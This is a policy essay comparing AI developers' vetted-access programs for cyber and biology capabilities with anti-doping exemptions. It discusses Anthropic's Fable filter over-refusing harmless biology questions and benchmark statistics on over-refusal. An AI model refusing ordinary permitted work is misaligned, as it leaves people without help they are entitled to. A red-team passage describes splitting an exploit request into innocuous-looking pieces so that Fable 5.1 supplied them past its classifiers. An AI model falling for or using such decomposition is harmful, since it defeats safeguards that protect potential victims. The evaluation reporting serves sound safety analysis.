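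At OpenAI, the same firm would fill in a form, verify the business through the identity-checking company Persona, and wait for OpenAI's review. Ordinary Daybreak approval excludes security services sold to others, so the firm would need to join a separate partner program for client work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, and the specialist testing firms NCC Group and SpecterOps among the members. As with Anthropic's managed services, the partner keeps control of the model and the client does not get direct access.

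OpenAI invites other security companies to apply, but it has not published a checklist as detailed as Anthropic's, so a five-person firm can't easily tell before applying whether it has a chance. Dishonest applicants can also use a public checklist to learn which documents to prepare. I still think Anthropic's approach is better, because many of the listed items are public records that are hard to fake.

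### How many people have access?

In April, before it introduced the Blue and Red tiers, OpenAI said it was expanding its program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Those figures describe the program's planned scale. Anthropic had announced roughly 200 organizations in Project Glasswing by June, but its announcements do not include the number of users in the Cyber Verification Program. Neither company appears to have published how many applications it has received or refused. Outsiders therefore know less about these programs than about exemptions in sport, where some organizations at least publish totals.

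Google does not appear to have published entry requirements for a comparable program of its own. It takes part in Anthropic's program as a launch partner of Project Glasswing and as a seller of Claude through its cloud service. Customers there still need Anthropic's approval for reduced safeguards. Amazon's cloud service similarly offers OpenAI's Daybreak, and OpenAI must approve anyone who wants to use it there.

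Only two companies run large programs, so each one's decisions matter a great deal to the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. If so, a testing firm that waits two months for a decision may lose clients to an equally honest rival that was approved in two weeks.

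## Who gets advanced biology help, and on what evidence?

Institutions get advanced biology help mainly by showing that they do legitimate research and can control which of their staff use the model. A penetration tester can show that the system's owner agreed to the test, which is stronger evidence. A biologist who wants to know how influenza evades immunity can't get equivalent permission, because nobody owns the virus. A funder or university biosafety committee may have approved the project, but they review laboratory work, not the questions a scientist asks an AI model.

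A wrong approval could also do far more damage, because a pathogen can copy itself and spread. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, says in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that the danger is also harder to measure than it is for cyber models. A cyber model can find a flaw and exploit it directly, but someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials and get laboratory procedures to work, so there is no clear point at which a model becomes dangerous. The need for materials also provides some protection, because a supplier of DNA or equipment may stop someone whom an AI developer wrongly approved.

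McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. This doesn't establish that any of the users intended to build a weapon. Vetting is meant to distinguish users who have that intent from those who don't.

The applicants also differ, because a penetration testing firm consists of security staff, while a typical university laboratory has a professor, some students who leave after a few years, and nobody whose job is to watch for insiders misusing their access.

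### OpenAI's two programs

OpenAI runs one program for its general models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences.

The first, Trusted Access for Biology Research, allows many uses, including vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health, biosafety, regulatory work, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence," which presumably means assessing biotech companies for investors. Few honest biologists would be turned down because of their purpose alone, but their institution must also have authorized the work.

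The warranties, which are promises with legal consequences, may be harder to meet. OpenAI asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who handles insider threats and oversees the program. A pharmaceutical company probably has all these controls already, but a small laboratory would have to rely on its university's. Customers also promise to report misuse promptly. A customer that gives false information breaches its contract, and one whose misuse leads to a claim by a third party has to cover OpenAI's costs.

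OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind in two tiers and decides which one an organization qualifies for, according to its November 2026 help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and includes more capable models, though OpenAI has so far given the newest, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, to only a limited set of organizations. Organizations in the Research tier have passed a more demanding review, and OpenAI monitors them less strictly than Discovery users.

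To apply, an authorized representative verifies the organization and describes the research and intended use. After OpenAI's reviews, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorizes activation. Approval covers internal work only, so a company can't build GPT-Rosalind into a product for customers. A separate academic plan, limited to the United States, lets a university laboratory's lead scientist apply on its behalf. This removes one obstacle for academics, but approval for one laboratory does not extend to the rest of the university.

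According to the July version of its application form, *Request access*, OpenAI looked for research with "clear public benefit," good governance and tight security, and checked the applicant's government ID. It also expected organizations to give access only to individuals with "a defined, approved need." The employer therefore judges need, as if a cycling team decided which of its own riders qualify for an exemption.

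OpenAI has also sought out users whose work it considers especially valuable. In May 2026 it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors access for developers of pandemic-preparedness tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invited academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams and mission-driven companies to apply, and announced access to GPT-Rosalind for selected US government and allied partners. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) named Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations among the early users. The coalition was applying the model to vaccine development during an Ebola outbreak.

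Approval does not remove every safeguard. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page from mid-2026, describes a program that gives select institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weaponization. The checks on applicants are imperfect, and if a dishonest one gets through, the model should still refuse the most dangerous requests.

### Anthropic and the US government

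Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which has safeguards that restrict biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos, which has fewer restrictions and is for vetted organizations. The US government has helped decide who gets Mythos since June 2026, when it put an earlier version, Mythos 5, under export controls. Later that month it let Anthropic restore access for more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). That approval was for trusted organizations in general, and a program for biologists took longer.

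In late August, Anthropic announced that it was setting up such a program with the government, called the Life Sciences Verification Program, and had enrolled its first participants. The company had changed Fable 5's biology filter that month, but Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug development, so most researchers in those fields had to use the less capable Opus models. The program was still invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from a software vendor.

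By late November, researchers could apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to seek advanced capabilities through the program, but the company does not seem to have published a checklist like the one for cybersecurity. The government helped establish the program, but it is unclear whether officials will read applications, as they do for Anthropic's highest cyber tier.

Most scientists may not need to apply for an exemption. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes the difference to the safeguards. A virologist would probably notice a bigger difference, because a general science test includes many tasks that a biology filter isn't meant to block.

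Both companies were accepting applications by the end of November 2026, but neither appears to have published how many biologists it had approved or refused. The named users are mostly large laboratories and well-known institutions. That may reflect which users the companies chose to publicize, so it isn't good evidence that small laboratories are failing the checks.

### Which questions should verification unlock?

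Vetted access only makes sense for requests that a model should refuse from the public but answer for a verified scientist. SecureBio tried to define that group in a benchmark called BioTIER, which it describes in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Fifteen subject experts with PhDs wrote 542 prompts and agreed on them over three rounds of review. They sorted the prompts into three categories:

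- *Catastrophe avoidance* (249 prompts) covers the most dangerous information, which models should refuse to give anyone.
- *Biomedical dual-use research of concern* (149 prompts) covers research knowledge that models should withhold from the public but give to verified researchers.
- *Related biology* (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, some of them close to dangerous topics, which models should always answer.

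SecureBio tested 52 models from ten major developers. The least cautious refused under 10% of the prompts in the first two categories, and the most cautious refused nearly all of them. Many models answered every question about harmless biology, and all of them answered at least 75%. The harmless questions that the cautious models refused usually bordered on a dangerous topic.

SecureBio concludes that most general models rarely refuse legitimate science. I think this is too generous, because the benchmark assumes the user is a member of the public and so counts refusing the 149 prompts in the middle category as correct. Those prompts make up 37% of the ones models are supposed to refuse. A model could get a perfect score while refusing all of them to a vaccine researcher who can't prove who she is. To test whether vetted access works, SecureBio would need to rerun the middle category through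 approved accounts. A good program would answer those prompts and still refuse the first category.

Safeguards also change quickly. During the three months in which SecureBio finished its study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% with no loss of helpfulness on harmless ones, while GPT-5.5 Pro's and Grok 4.20's refusals of dangerous prompts fell. A researcher who needed special access one month might not need it the next.

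The strongest objection to vetting is that dangerous help may be available elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, all refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio estimates that these models are about four months behind closed ones, and warns that closed models' safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are free. Vetting is most valuable for abilities that only the newest closed models have, and its value for any particular ability may not last long.

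### Matching the proof to the risk

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, has published the most detailed proposal for who should get access, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It covers specialized tools trained on biological data, such as programs that predict a protein's shape or design a virus for gene therapy. The proposal is based on a workshop and interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

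The framework is based on the idea that risk depends on both the tool and the form of access. Someone who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. Someone who uses it through an API, a connection to a copy that the developer runs, can do neither, and the developer can watch for odd requests. The framework therefore has lighter requirements for API users.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
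|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns from the sequences of many kinds of organism, but nobody has validated it in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade immunity, but is unlikely to work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
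| 4, high | Learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments on what the variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

A developer chooses a level by considering how much the tool could help with tasks such as making a virus more virulent or disguising a sequence from DNA screening. The level can rise if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or can work across many organisms. Carter and Butchello admit that there is no established way to assign levels. Two developers could easily disagree about the same tool, and a developer that wants many users has a reason to choose the lower level.

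Suppose a doctoral student in virology wants a tool from level 4. The developer would first confirm that her email address or phone number works and that she belongs to a relevant institution. For access through an API, the developer would also check her ID or speak to her by video, and look for a link to science, such as a publication or a conference talk. To download the full model, she would have to document her project with a grant or evidence of her university's support, and the developer might call a colleague who knows her plans.

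These checks are sensible but narrower than their labels. The checks for "a reason to access the tool" mostly concern who the applicant is. Those for "a specific project that requires access" can confirm that the project exists, but the developer does not have to consider, as a TUE committee would, whether a safer alternative would work.

DNA suppliers often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval when a customer orders a sequence resembling part of a pathogen or toxin. The framework doesn't require this even at level 4. Carter and Butchello justify the difference by noting that the tools supply only information, while a DNA company ships physical material. They also warn that measures of legitimacy often favor established, well-funded institutions. One of their interviewees wanted a person to judge what users submit, as well as automated checks.

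### The same idea for training data

A developer can't vet the users of a model that someone else trains on public data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes restricting the most sensitive new data before it reaches model developers.

They have some evidence that this could work. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. When some of Bloomfield's coauthors trained it further on these viruses, it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. People who had the data could therefore partly undo the effect of leaving it out.

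The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biology | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Identity accreditation |
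| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the upper levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they bring their code. They could take out results that had passed a check, but not the data. Health researchers in England already study patient records in a similar way. Such a system would need much more computing power for AI training. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to help pay for it so that small laboratories can comply.

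This arrangement requires less trust in the applicant than a download does, because a dishonest researcher would still have to get the data past the output check. It would not help with data that is already public, because the proposed rules cover only newly created data. It could also fail if models learn enough from ordinary gene sequences. The proposal assumes that experiments showing what each mutation does are especially important, but several existing models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will replicate. The proposal acknowledges that its levels would have to be revised if this turned out to be generally true.

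### What existing credentials can prove

Biologists already have many credentials, but most prove only part of the case for access. A university email address shows affiliation, though undergraduates and visitors may have one. An ORCID, the ID number researchers use to track their publications, is free to anyone who registers. Publications are better evidence because they take years to accumulate and reviewers can check them, but a first-year student has none. A grant shows that a funder judged a project worthwhile, usually without asking whether an AI model might give dangerous help with it.

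Biosafety approval comes closest to the evidence an AI developer wants, because it shows that a committee has considered the hazards of a particular project. But as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, the main US biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that take money from the National Institutes of Health, so a private company may have no approval to show. A biologist who works only on a computer may not have one either.

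A developer could check a scientist's government ID and publication record and call the university's biosafety office. Together, these credentials would be much harder to fake than any one of them alone, but the developer would still learn little about what the scientist will ask the model next month.

### The Select Agent Program

The United States already licenses people who handle dangerous pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, requires laboratories to register before possessing any of several dozen listed germs and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax.

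Registration lasts up to three years and covers specific agents, places and work. The laboratory must appoint a responsible official, keep an inventory and write plans for security, safety and emergencies. Inspectors can visit without notice.

Every person who will have access also needs a security risk assessment from the FBI. The applicant provides fingerprints, and the FBI searches its records for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or citizenship of a country that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism. The FBI does not assess the person's scientific ability or plans. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the laboratory must also judge whether each person is suitable and keep watching for signs of trouble.

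Need plays a small part in who gets access. The 2002 law behind the program requires a laboratory to have a lawful purpose and to give access only to people it judges to have a legitimate need. OpenAI's approach to GPT-Rosalind is very similar. The program requires regulators to approve an individual project only if it involves one of a few restricted experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug doctors use against it.

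Under one of the program's exemptions, a hospital laboratory that finds anthrax in a patient's sample does not have to register first, but it must report the finding and then transfer or destroy the sample, normally within seven days. Like an athlete's emergency exemption, this one follows an unplanned event and covers only a short period. Regulators also exclude certain weakened strains and small amounts of toxins, so many researchers don't have to apply.

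An AI developer could accept Select Agent approval as strong evidence of identity and a clean record, but should not require it. The Select Agent list leaves out many viruses that vaccine researchers study, including seasonal influenza. Scientists who work only with digital sequences generally have no reason to register, and under such a requirement they would need a lab with listed pathogens to qualify for access.

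The license has not prevented serious failures. In 2015 officials discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that nearly 200 laboratories worldwide had received it over 12 years. No background check would have caught this, because the problem was a faulty procedure. In 2017 the GAO also criticized the program for a lack of independence, since the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it and it oversees their own laboratories.

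The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are a harder case. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefense laboratory. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The attack also came before the 2002 law, so it was not a failure of the current program. But Ivins had a verified identity, a respected institution, a long publication record and an approved project on anthrax vaccines. If the FBI was right, the sender would have passed nearly every check that AI developers now apply to biologists, including a test of whether he needed the anthrax.

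## When is it better to narrow the ban than to exempt people from it?

If committees keep approving the same request from large numbers of honest people, the ban may cover too much. Each application takes up the time of an athlete and several doctors, and committees nearly always approve it. Narrowing the ban would give everyone the same permission without an application.

A large number of applications does not prove that the ban is too wide, because cheats apply too. In 2013, about 10% of the roster places in Major League Baseball had exemptions for attention-deficit drugs, but it was impossible to tell from the total how many players needed them. Sports officials once had a similar problem with asthma inhalers and eventually learned enough to change the rule.

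### Asthma inhalers

Salbutamol, the drug in most reliever inhalers, relaxes the muscles around the airways. Large doses or swallowed tablets can also make athletes stronger. Ken Fitch is an Australian sports physician who advised the International Olympic Committee on asthma. In *The enigma of inhaled salbutamol and sport* (2017), he calculates that the status of inhaled salbutamol has changed more often over 45 years than that of any other substance on the Prohibited List.

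The IOC began granting exemptions at the 1992 Barcelona Games. Its medical commission feared that athletes would abuse the exemptions, so it gave them little publicity and left them out of the Olympic medical code for eight years, according to *Therapeutic use exemptions (TUEs) at the Olympic Games 1992-2012* (2013).

Arie's *What can we learn from asthma in elite athletes?* reports that about 20% of the US team at the 1996 Atlanta Games declared asthma problems, and that tests in 2004 found asthma in almost 21% of the British team, compared with 8% of the British population. At the Atlanta, Sydney and Athens Games, 15% of cyclists and 11% of swimmers used short-acting inhalers, but only 1.1% of gymnasts did, according to *Overuse of Short-Acting Beta-2 Agonists (SABAs) in Elite Athletes*. This pattern could be a sign of cheating, since endurance athletes might hope to gain most from easier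 breathing, but it also fits the theory that years of heavy breathing damage the airways.

Lung tests could help show whether an athlete had asthma, but *The asthmatic athlete, inhaled beta agonists and performance* (2002) reports that many doctors had prescribed inhalers to athletes without them. Starting with the 2002 Winter Games, the IOC required clinical and laboratory evidence of asthma. If the evidence did not satisfy an independent panel, the athlete could take a test that involved breathing dry air hard for several minutes. The result counted as proof of asthma if the amount of air the athlete could blow out in one second then fell by at least 10%.

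Many athletes met the new standard, including 193 of about 2,500 competitors at the 2006 Winter Games. Only 32.1% of the 193 had had asthma as children, and 48.7% said it had started at age 20 or later. Because of this, Fitch suspected in *β2-Agonists at the Olympic Games* that intense training was a cause. At the 2008 Beijing Games, 658 athletes, or 6.1% of competitors, had approval to inhale salbutamol.

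WADA's first rules, in 2004, were more lenient than the IOC's. They introduced an abbreviated exemption, which required little more than written notice from a doctor. It covered salbutamol, three similar inhaled drugs, and inhaled corticosteroids. At the Olympics, the IOC's medical commission still assessed the abbreviated forms, according to World Rowing's *Asthma and Olympic rowers* (2011).

In 2009 WADA ended the abbreviated exemption for salbutamol and similar drugs because of concern that athletes were using them unnecessarily. Athletes then needed a full exemption, with a detailed medical history and a lung test. This was the strictest version of the rule. Between 2010 and 2012, WADA began letting athletes inhale salbutamol, salmeterol and formoterol without an exemption, up to a set dose. For salbutamol the daily limit is 1,600 micrograms, about 16 puffs of a standard inhaler. *Anti-doping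 Policy, Therapeutic Use Exemption and Medication Use in Athletes with Asthma* attributes the change to the burden of paperwork and to limited evidence that inhaled doses improve performance.

Worldwide counts of applications before and after the change are not readily available, but exemptions became much rarer at the Olympics. In Beijing, 6.1% of athletes had approval for salbutamol alone. Over the next five Games, exemptions for all drugs covered 0.9% of individual entries. The figures come from different records and count slightly different things, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

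### Was it safe to let athletes use inhalers?

Many trials of inhaled salbutamol have found no clear performance benefit, though some competition results made the new rule look risky. Winter reports in *Are asthma medicines unofficial performance enhancing drugs?* that the 17% of cyclists registered as asthmatic at the Beijing Games won 29% of the individual medals. Fitch also found that athletes with asthma had consistently outperformed their rivals, but he concluded in *An overview of asthma and airway hyper-responsiveness in Olympic athletes* (2012) that the treatment did not seem to be the reason.

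WADA could also roughly separate the harmless use from the harmful one. It still bans salbutamol tablets and excessive inhaled doses, and laboratories look for both by testing whether the drug in an athlete's urine exceeds the limit of 1,000 nanograms per milliliter.

That line is not very accurate. The IOC set it in 2001 based on a study done for another purpose. At least 25 athletes have exceeded it, some after inhaling no more than the permitted dose, according to a 2019 paper by Fitch on how well urine tests reflect what an athlete inhaled. The narrower ban therefore replaced many applications with a small number of disputed tests, but it still led to some wrong decisions about honest athletes.

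Terbutaline, another asthma drug, shows why an agreed urine limit matters. It works much like salbutamol, and doctors in Europe prescribe it widely, but high doses can improve sprinting. When WADA relaxed the rules on salbutamol, it had no agreed urine limit for terbutaline, so athletes still needed an exemption to inhale it. *Asthma in athletes*, a 2026 review, notes that they may still need one.

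The old system had a medical benefit that the new one lacks. Athletes who had to prove they had asthma got a proper lung test, and some must have learned that they had been treating the wrong condition. About a quarter of British family doctors and other primary care clinicians start treatment based on symptoms and history alone, according to a survey cited in *Anti-doping Policy, Therapeutic Use Exemption and Medication Use in Athletes with Asthma*. But under the old system, fear of breaking the rules may also have kept some athletes with asthma from using an inhaler at all.

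WADA could also narrow bans by sport, but it rarely does. Its *Guidelines for the International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions* (2020) state that beta-blockers are the only exception to a single list for all sports. Every other drug on the list is banned even in sports where it would not help. One list is easier to learn and enforce, but some athletes must apply for an exemption even though banning the drug in their sport does not protect any rival.

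### Corticosteroid injections

WADA instead widened its ban on corticosteroids, the class of drugs in the Wiggins case. Since January 1, 2022, it has banned all corticosteroid injections in competition. Before then, athletes could not swallow the drugs or inject them into a vein or muscle in competition, but a doctor could inject them into a sore joint or around a tendon without an exemption.

The reason for the change was that enough of the drug can pass from the joint into the bloodstream to match the levels produced by the banned routes, and those levels may improve performance. In several studies, for example, athletes who swallowed corticosteroids could keep up hard but submaximal exercise for longer. A urine test also could not reliably show where the drug had been injected, so a cyclist who had injected a muscle to gain an advantage could claim that the injection was for a bad knee.

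Athletes with bad knees can still get corticosteroid injections if they wait long enough before competing. WADA's published minimum is three days for most corticosteroids injected into a joint and ten days for triamcinolone. An athlete who can't wait may seek an exemption. Inhaled corticosteroids remain permitted, because studies at normal doses have not found that they improve performance.

### Anthropic's biology filter

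Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a ban that was much too wide. The model's filters sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. AIChief reported that Fable would not define mitochondria, say what causes hay fever, or explain how mRNA vaccines and asthma medicine work.

The company knew the filter was blocking harmless questions, but waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Filters of all kinds affected fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, so the loss was small for most users but large for anyone who wanted to ask about biology.

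Exemptions could not have solved this problem. Someone with hay fever would not submit proof of identity and a research plan to find out what is causing their symptoms, and a developer could not review millions of such applications anyway.

Anthropic instead rewrote the filter, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filter is a classifier trained on a "constitution," written rules about what to allow and block. Over several weeks, staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier.

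In the company's tests, the new version of the filter reduced biology fallbacks, in which a request goes to a weaker model instead of Fable, by about 85%. If the new filter is right about the requests it now lets through, most of what the old one blocked was harmless, and the company could tell that without knowing who was asking.

In September, Anthropic made a similar change to its cybersecurity filter, which it had widened two months earlier after the Amazon report of a way around it. The new Fable 5.1 could look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said the earlier blocks were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost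 structures and safeguards* (2026).

The table shows the limits after these changes. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes much the same limits for the current Fable 5.2.

| Field | Fable generally answers | Fable generally passes to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Questions about symptoms and lab results, biology lessons, many clinical tasks | Virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design |
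| Cybersecurity | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, responding to incidents, finding flaws in source code | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws in compiled programs |

Anthropic blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the versions that run on a computer and are hard for a person to read. It does so because attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source code. Anthropic accepts that this also stops some people with innocent reasons.

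### What the 85% figure leaves out

Anthropic could have made the filter block 85% fewer requests either by making it more accurate or by making it less strict. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests the old and new versions let through. The August announcement gives neither number. It says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful requests and dual-use research.

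Anthropic published more about cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers flagged essentially every harmful request in its test set. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two, both dual-use.

Another tester, Trajectory Labs, found a weakness that these totals would not show. Its staff spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known flaws, and never got a complete exploit from Fable alone. But in ten sessions they split a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable supplied the pieces. In four of those sessions, they then got a working exploit with help from a weaker model. The method took a lot of manual work, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar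 results without Fable. Still, the sessions show that a filter can classify every request correctly by its content and fail to detect the purpose of the series.

None of these tests measures how often dangerous requests succeed in ordinary use. That rate would be hard to estimate because the company would first have to find the requests its filter missed.

### A rule of thumb

Narrowing a ban helps every user, honest or dishonest. An exemption helps only those who apply and are approved, including any dishonest applicants who fool the reviewers. Narrowing is therefore better if exemptions would leave many honest people without access, and if the dishonest people whom reviewers would have stopped are few or could do little harm.

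This suggests that developers should narrow the ban when many people want the capability for harmless purposes and the content of a request shows that it is harmless. They should exempt people when an honest user and a dishonest one would send the same request.

The rule fits the sports cases if we treat an athlete's urine sample as the request. Thousands of athletes wanted to inhale salbutamol, and a sample could usually distinguish normal use from abuse. With corticosteroid injections, a sample from an athlete with a sore knee could look the same as one from a cheat.

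Anthropic takes a similar view of cybersecurity. It sorts requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as penetration testing, low-risk dual use such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as fixing known flaws. In the high-risk group, no filter can separate legitimate requests from harmful ones using the request alone, because the difference, according to Anthropic, is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization."

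A user might ask how to alter the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy so that patients' immune systems do not destroy it. A company developing a treatment needs the answer, but similar knowledge could help someone design a dangerous virus. Rewriting the filter's rules would not separate the two users, because both could ask in the same words. Honest users are also fairly few, and most work for institutions that can vouch for them. An exemption is therefore the better choice, and Anthropic reserves this kind of work for verified scientists.

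A cybersecurity example is less clear-cut. Suppose a user pastes in source code and asks for any security flaws. Honest demand for this is enormous, because every programmer has reason to check their own work. Having the code is some evidence that the user is innocent, since outsiders usually can't see a company's source code. But anyone can download open-source code, including an attacker who wants to break into the many systems that run it.

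The rule does not settle this case by content alone, so the decision has to depend on the likely harm. Many other models can already find common flaws, and a defender who finds one can fix it for everybody. Both facts favor narrowing the ban, as Anthropic did. The balance would change if a new model could find serious flaws that no other model could, because the first attacker to use it might have weeks before anyone produced a fix.

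If the same user then asks for a working exploit, the case for an exemption is much stronger. A programmer can usually fix a flaw without an exploit. The people who need one are mainly penetration testers and criminals, and both may ask for identical code.

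## Do the anti-doping tests of need carry over to AI?

The tests carry over only in part. When the wording of a request isn't enough to decide whether to grant it, a developer could judge need, as TUE committees do with their four criteria. The criterion about permitted alternatives carries over best, and may be easier to apply to AI than to medicine. The criterion about diagnosis carries over partly, and the other two hardly at all.

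| What an athlete must show | Closest AI equivalent | Does a program require it? | Could a developer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosed condition | An authorized task | Yes for cybersecurity, but mostly on the applicant's word | Often for one job, rarely for a year of future work |
| No reasonable permitted alternative | The standard model or a lower tier will not do | Only for Anthropic's Specialized Access | Yes, by trying the task on the lower tier |
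| No enhancement beyond normal health | No capability beyond the task | No | Not with the present tiers |
| A need that earlier doping did not cause | A need that earlier misuse did not cause | Not in any published checklist | Partly, from the developer's own records |

### An authorized task

A diagnosis is useful to a committee because it describes the athlete's present condition and was made by someone other than the athlete. The closest equivalent in AI is a task that someone with the right authority has approved, such as a penetration test that the system's owner has agreed to. The applicant's profession is not equivalent, since a certified tester may want to break into a system without the owner's consent.

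OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and forbids dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization." A tester allowed to attack a company's website who moves on to its payroll records would break that rule. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rely on the applicant's promise, and neither routinely checks with the system's owner.

A developer could check a single job more thoroughly. It could ask the owner to publish a code on the website under test, which is how many online services confirm that a customer controls a domain. It could also consult the lists that bug bounty programs publish of what outsiders may attack. But a developer can't reach a company's private network to look for a code, and a firm that runs 40 tests a year would need 40 checks. A TUE committee can check less often, because one decision about a chronic illness can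 stand for years.

In biology, no owner can give permission, so the nearest equivalent is a specific research project. Carter and Butchello would require proof of such a project only from people who want to download the riskiest tools. They accept that these decisions ultimately depend on the reviewers' good-faith judgment.

### No lower tier would do

WADA removed its own version of this test, the question of permitted alternatives, from the first draft of the 2027 rules. It restored the question after strong objections during consultation, according to WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*. Most anti-doping organizations agreed that doctors don't usually consider whether an alternative is permitted in sport, but WADA kept the question because it could still help committees in some cases.

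Applicants for Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity program, must list what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic also advises approved organizations to give the higher tier only to "the small group whose work is still blocked" in the lower one. Applicants for Defense or Red Team Access don't have to show that the standard model failed. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Daybreak Blue, but its published rules don't require applicants for Red to prove that Blue was inadequate.

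Developers could ask for this proof at every tier without much trouble, because trying a weaker AI model takes a few minutes and endangers nobody, unlike trying a permitted drug first. An applicant could submit five typical tasks, and the developer could run them on the lower tier to see which ones it blocks.

A blocked task would not prove that an applicant needs an exemption, because a skilled security tester can write an exploit without AI. But WADA requires only that there be no *reasonable* alternative, and three weeks of manual work may not be reasonable if attackers can do the same job in an afternoon. Some blocks are also mistakes, which the developer should fix for everyone.

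This test does little to expose liars, since the lower tier would block a criminal's request too. It mainly helps by keeping the number of people with access small, which leaves fewer accounts to steal and fewer insiders who might misuse one. Computer security has long had a similar rule, least privilege, which gives users only the permissions their work requires.

### Help that stops at the task

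An athlete's certificate for insulin sets a dose, but an AI access tier has no comparable limit because it covers a whole class of help. For example, a firm hired to test one shop's website also gets help writing exploits for many other kinds of system.

The companies limit access in other ways, such as Anthropic's caps on users and OpenAI's Daybreak toggle. Anthropic also keeps its biology safeguards in place for approved security staff. These measures limit who can get help, when, and in which field, but a user with a legitimate job can still ask for far more than the job requires.

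The Court of Arbitration for Sport required the shooters Berger and Ungerank to prove that a heart drug would not also improve their shooting. If an AI developer applied the enhancement criterion as strictly, a penetration tester would have to prove that help with an exploit could not be used against anyone but the client. No tester could prove this, so none would qualify.

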